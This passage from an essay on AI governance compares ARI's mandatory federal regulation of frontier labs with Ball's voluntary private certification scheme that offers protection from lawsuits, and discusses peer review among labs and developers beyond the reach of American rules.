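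Another problem, as Responsible Care suggests, is that the labs whose models people misuse most might be the keenest to join, because they would gain most from the protection. Unlike the chemical companies in Responsible Care, they would at least have to pass an audit. Victims could also lose compensation even when a certified lab had been ordinarily careless. Ball suggests compromises, such as removing the protection above $500 million in damage. The protection would not cover harm from a lab's own use of its models, so OpenAI would still have to answer for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

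| | ARI | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every large frontier developer, by law | Labs that choose to |
| Who sets the standards | A federal regulator | Competing private bodies with government licences |
| Who checks the labs | Government examiners, perhaps later with private auditors | The private body |
| What a lab that refuses faces | Penalties, and possibly an order to stop | Lawsuits over its customers' misuse |
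| What a lab that complies gains | No protection from lawsuits | Protection from most lawsuits over misuse |

Neither plan has labs review one another, but peer review would fit into both. ARI's examiners could use its findings to decide what to inspect. One of Ball's private bodies could work like INPO, with engineers on loan from several labs. ARI's plan would deal better with a lab that joins but ignores the findings, because examiners would already be inside the lab and the regulator could act on what they saw. Ball's plan would probably be easier to pass, since it offers companies something they want.

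### Developers beyond the reach of the rules

Some developers would stay outside any American scheme. ARI's threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as training methods improve. ARI proposes that the regulator adjust the threshold and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. Foreign developers are harder to regulate, because an American regulator could do little about a model trained in China beyond restricting its use in the United States. Once a developer releases a model's weights publicly, nobody can recall every copy.

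When labs in a scheme ask for weaker rules, they will point to the labs that refused to join. This argument is fair when a rule slows them down, but much weaker when a rule only requires them to report incidents or let an examiner see their records, because that reduces their lead only slightly.

Public attention might influence some developers that the law cannot reach. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have had a greater effect on non-members than on members, perhaps because it led outsiders to look more closely at companies that had not joined. A public list of the labs that accept peer review could put similar pressure on the rest, at least those that sell to governments, banks and other cautious customers. The list would matter much less to a developer that gives its models away.
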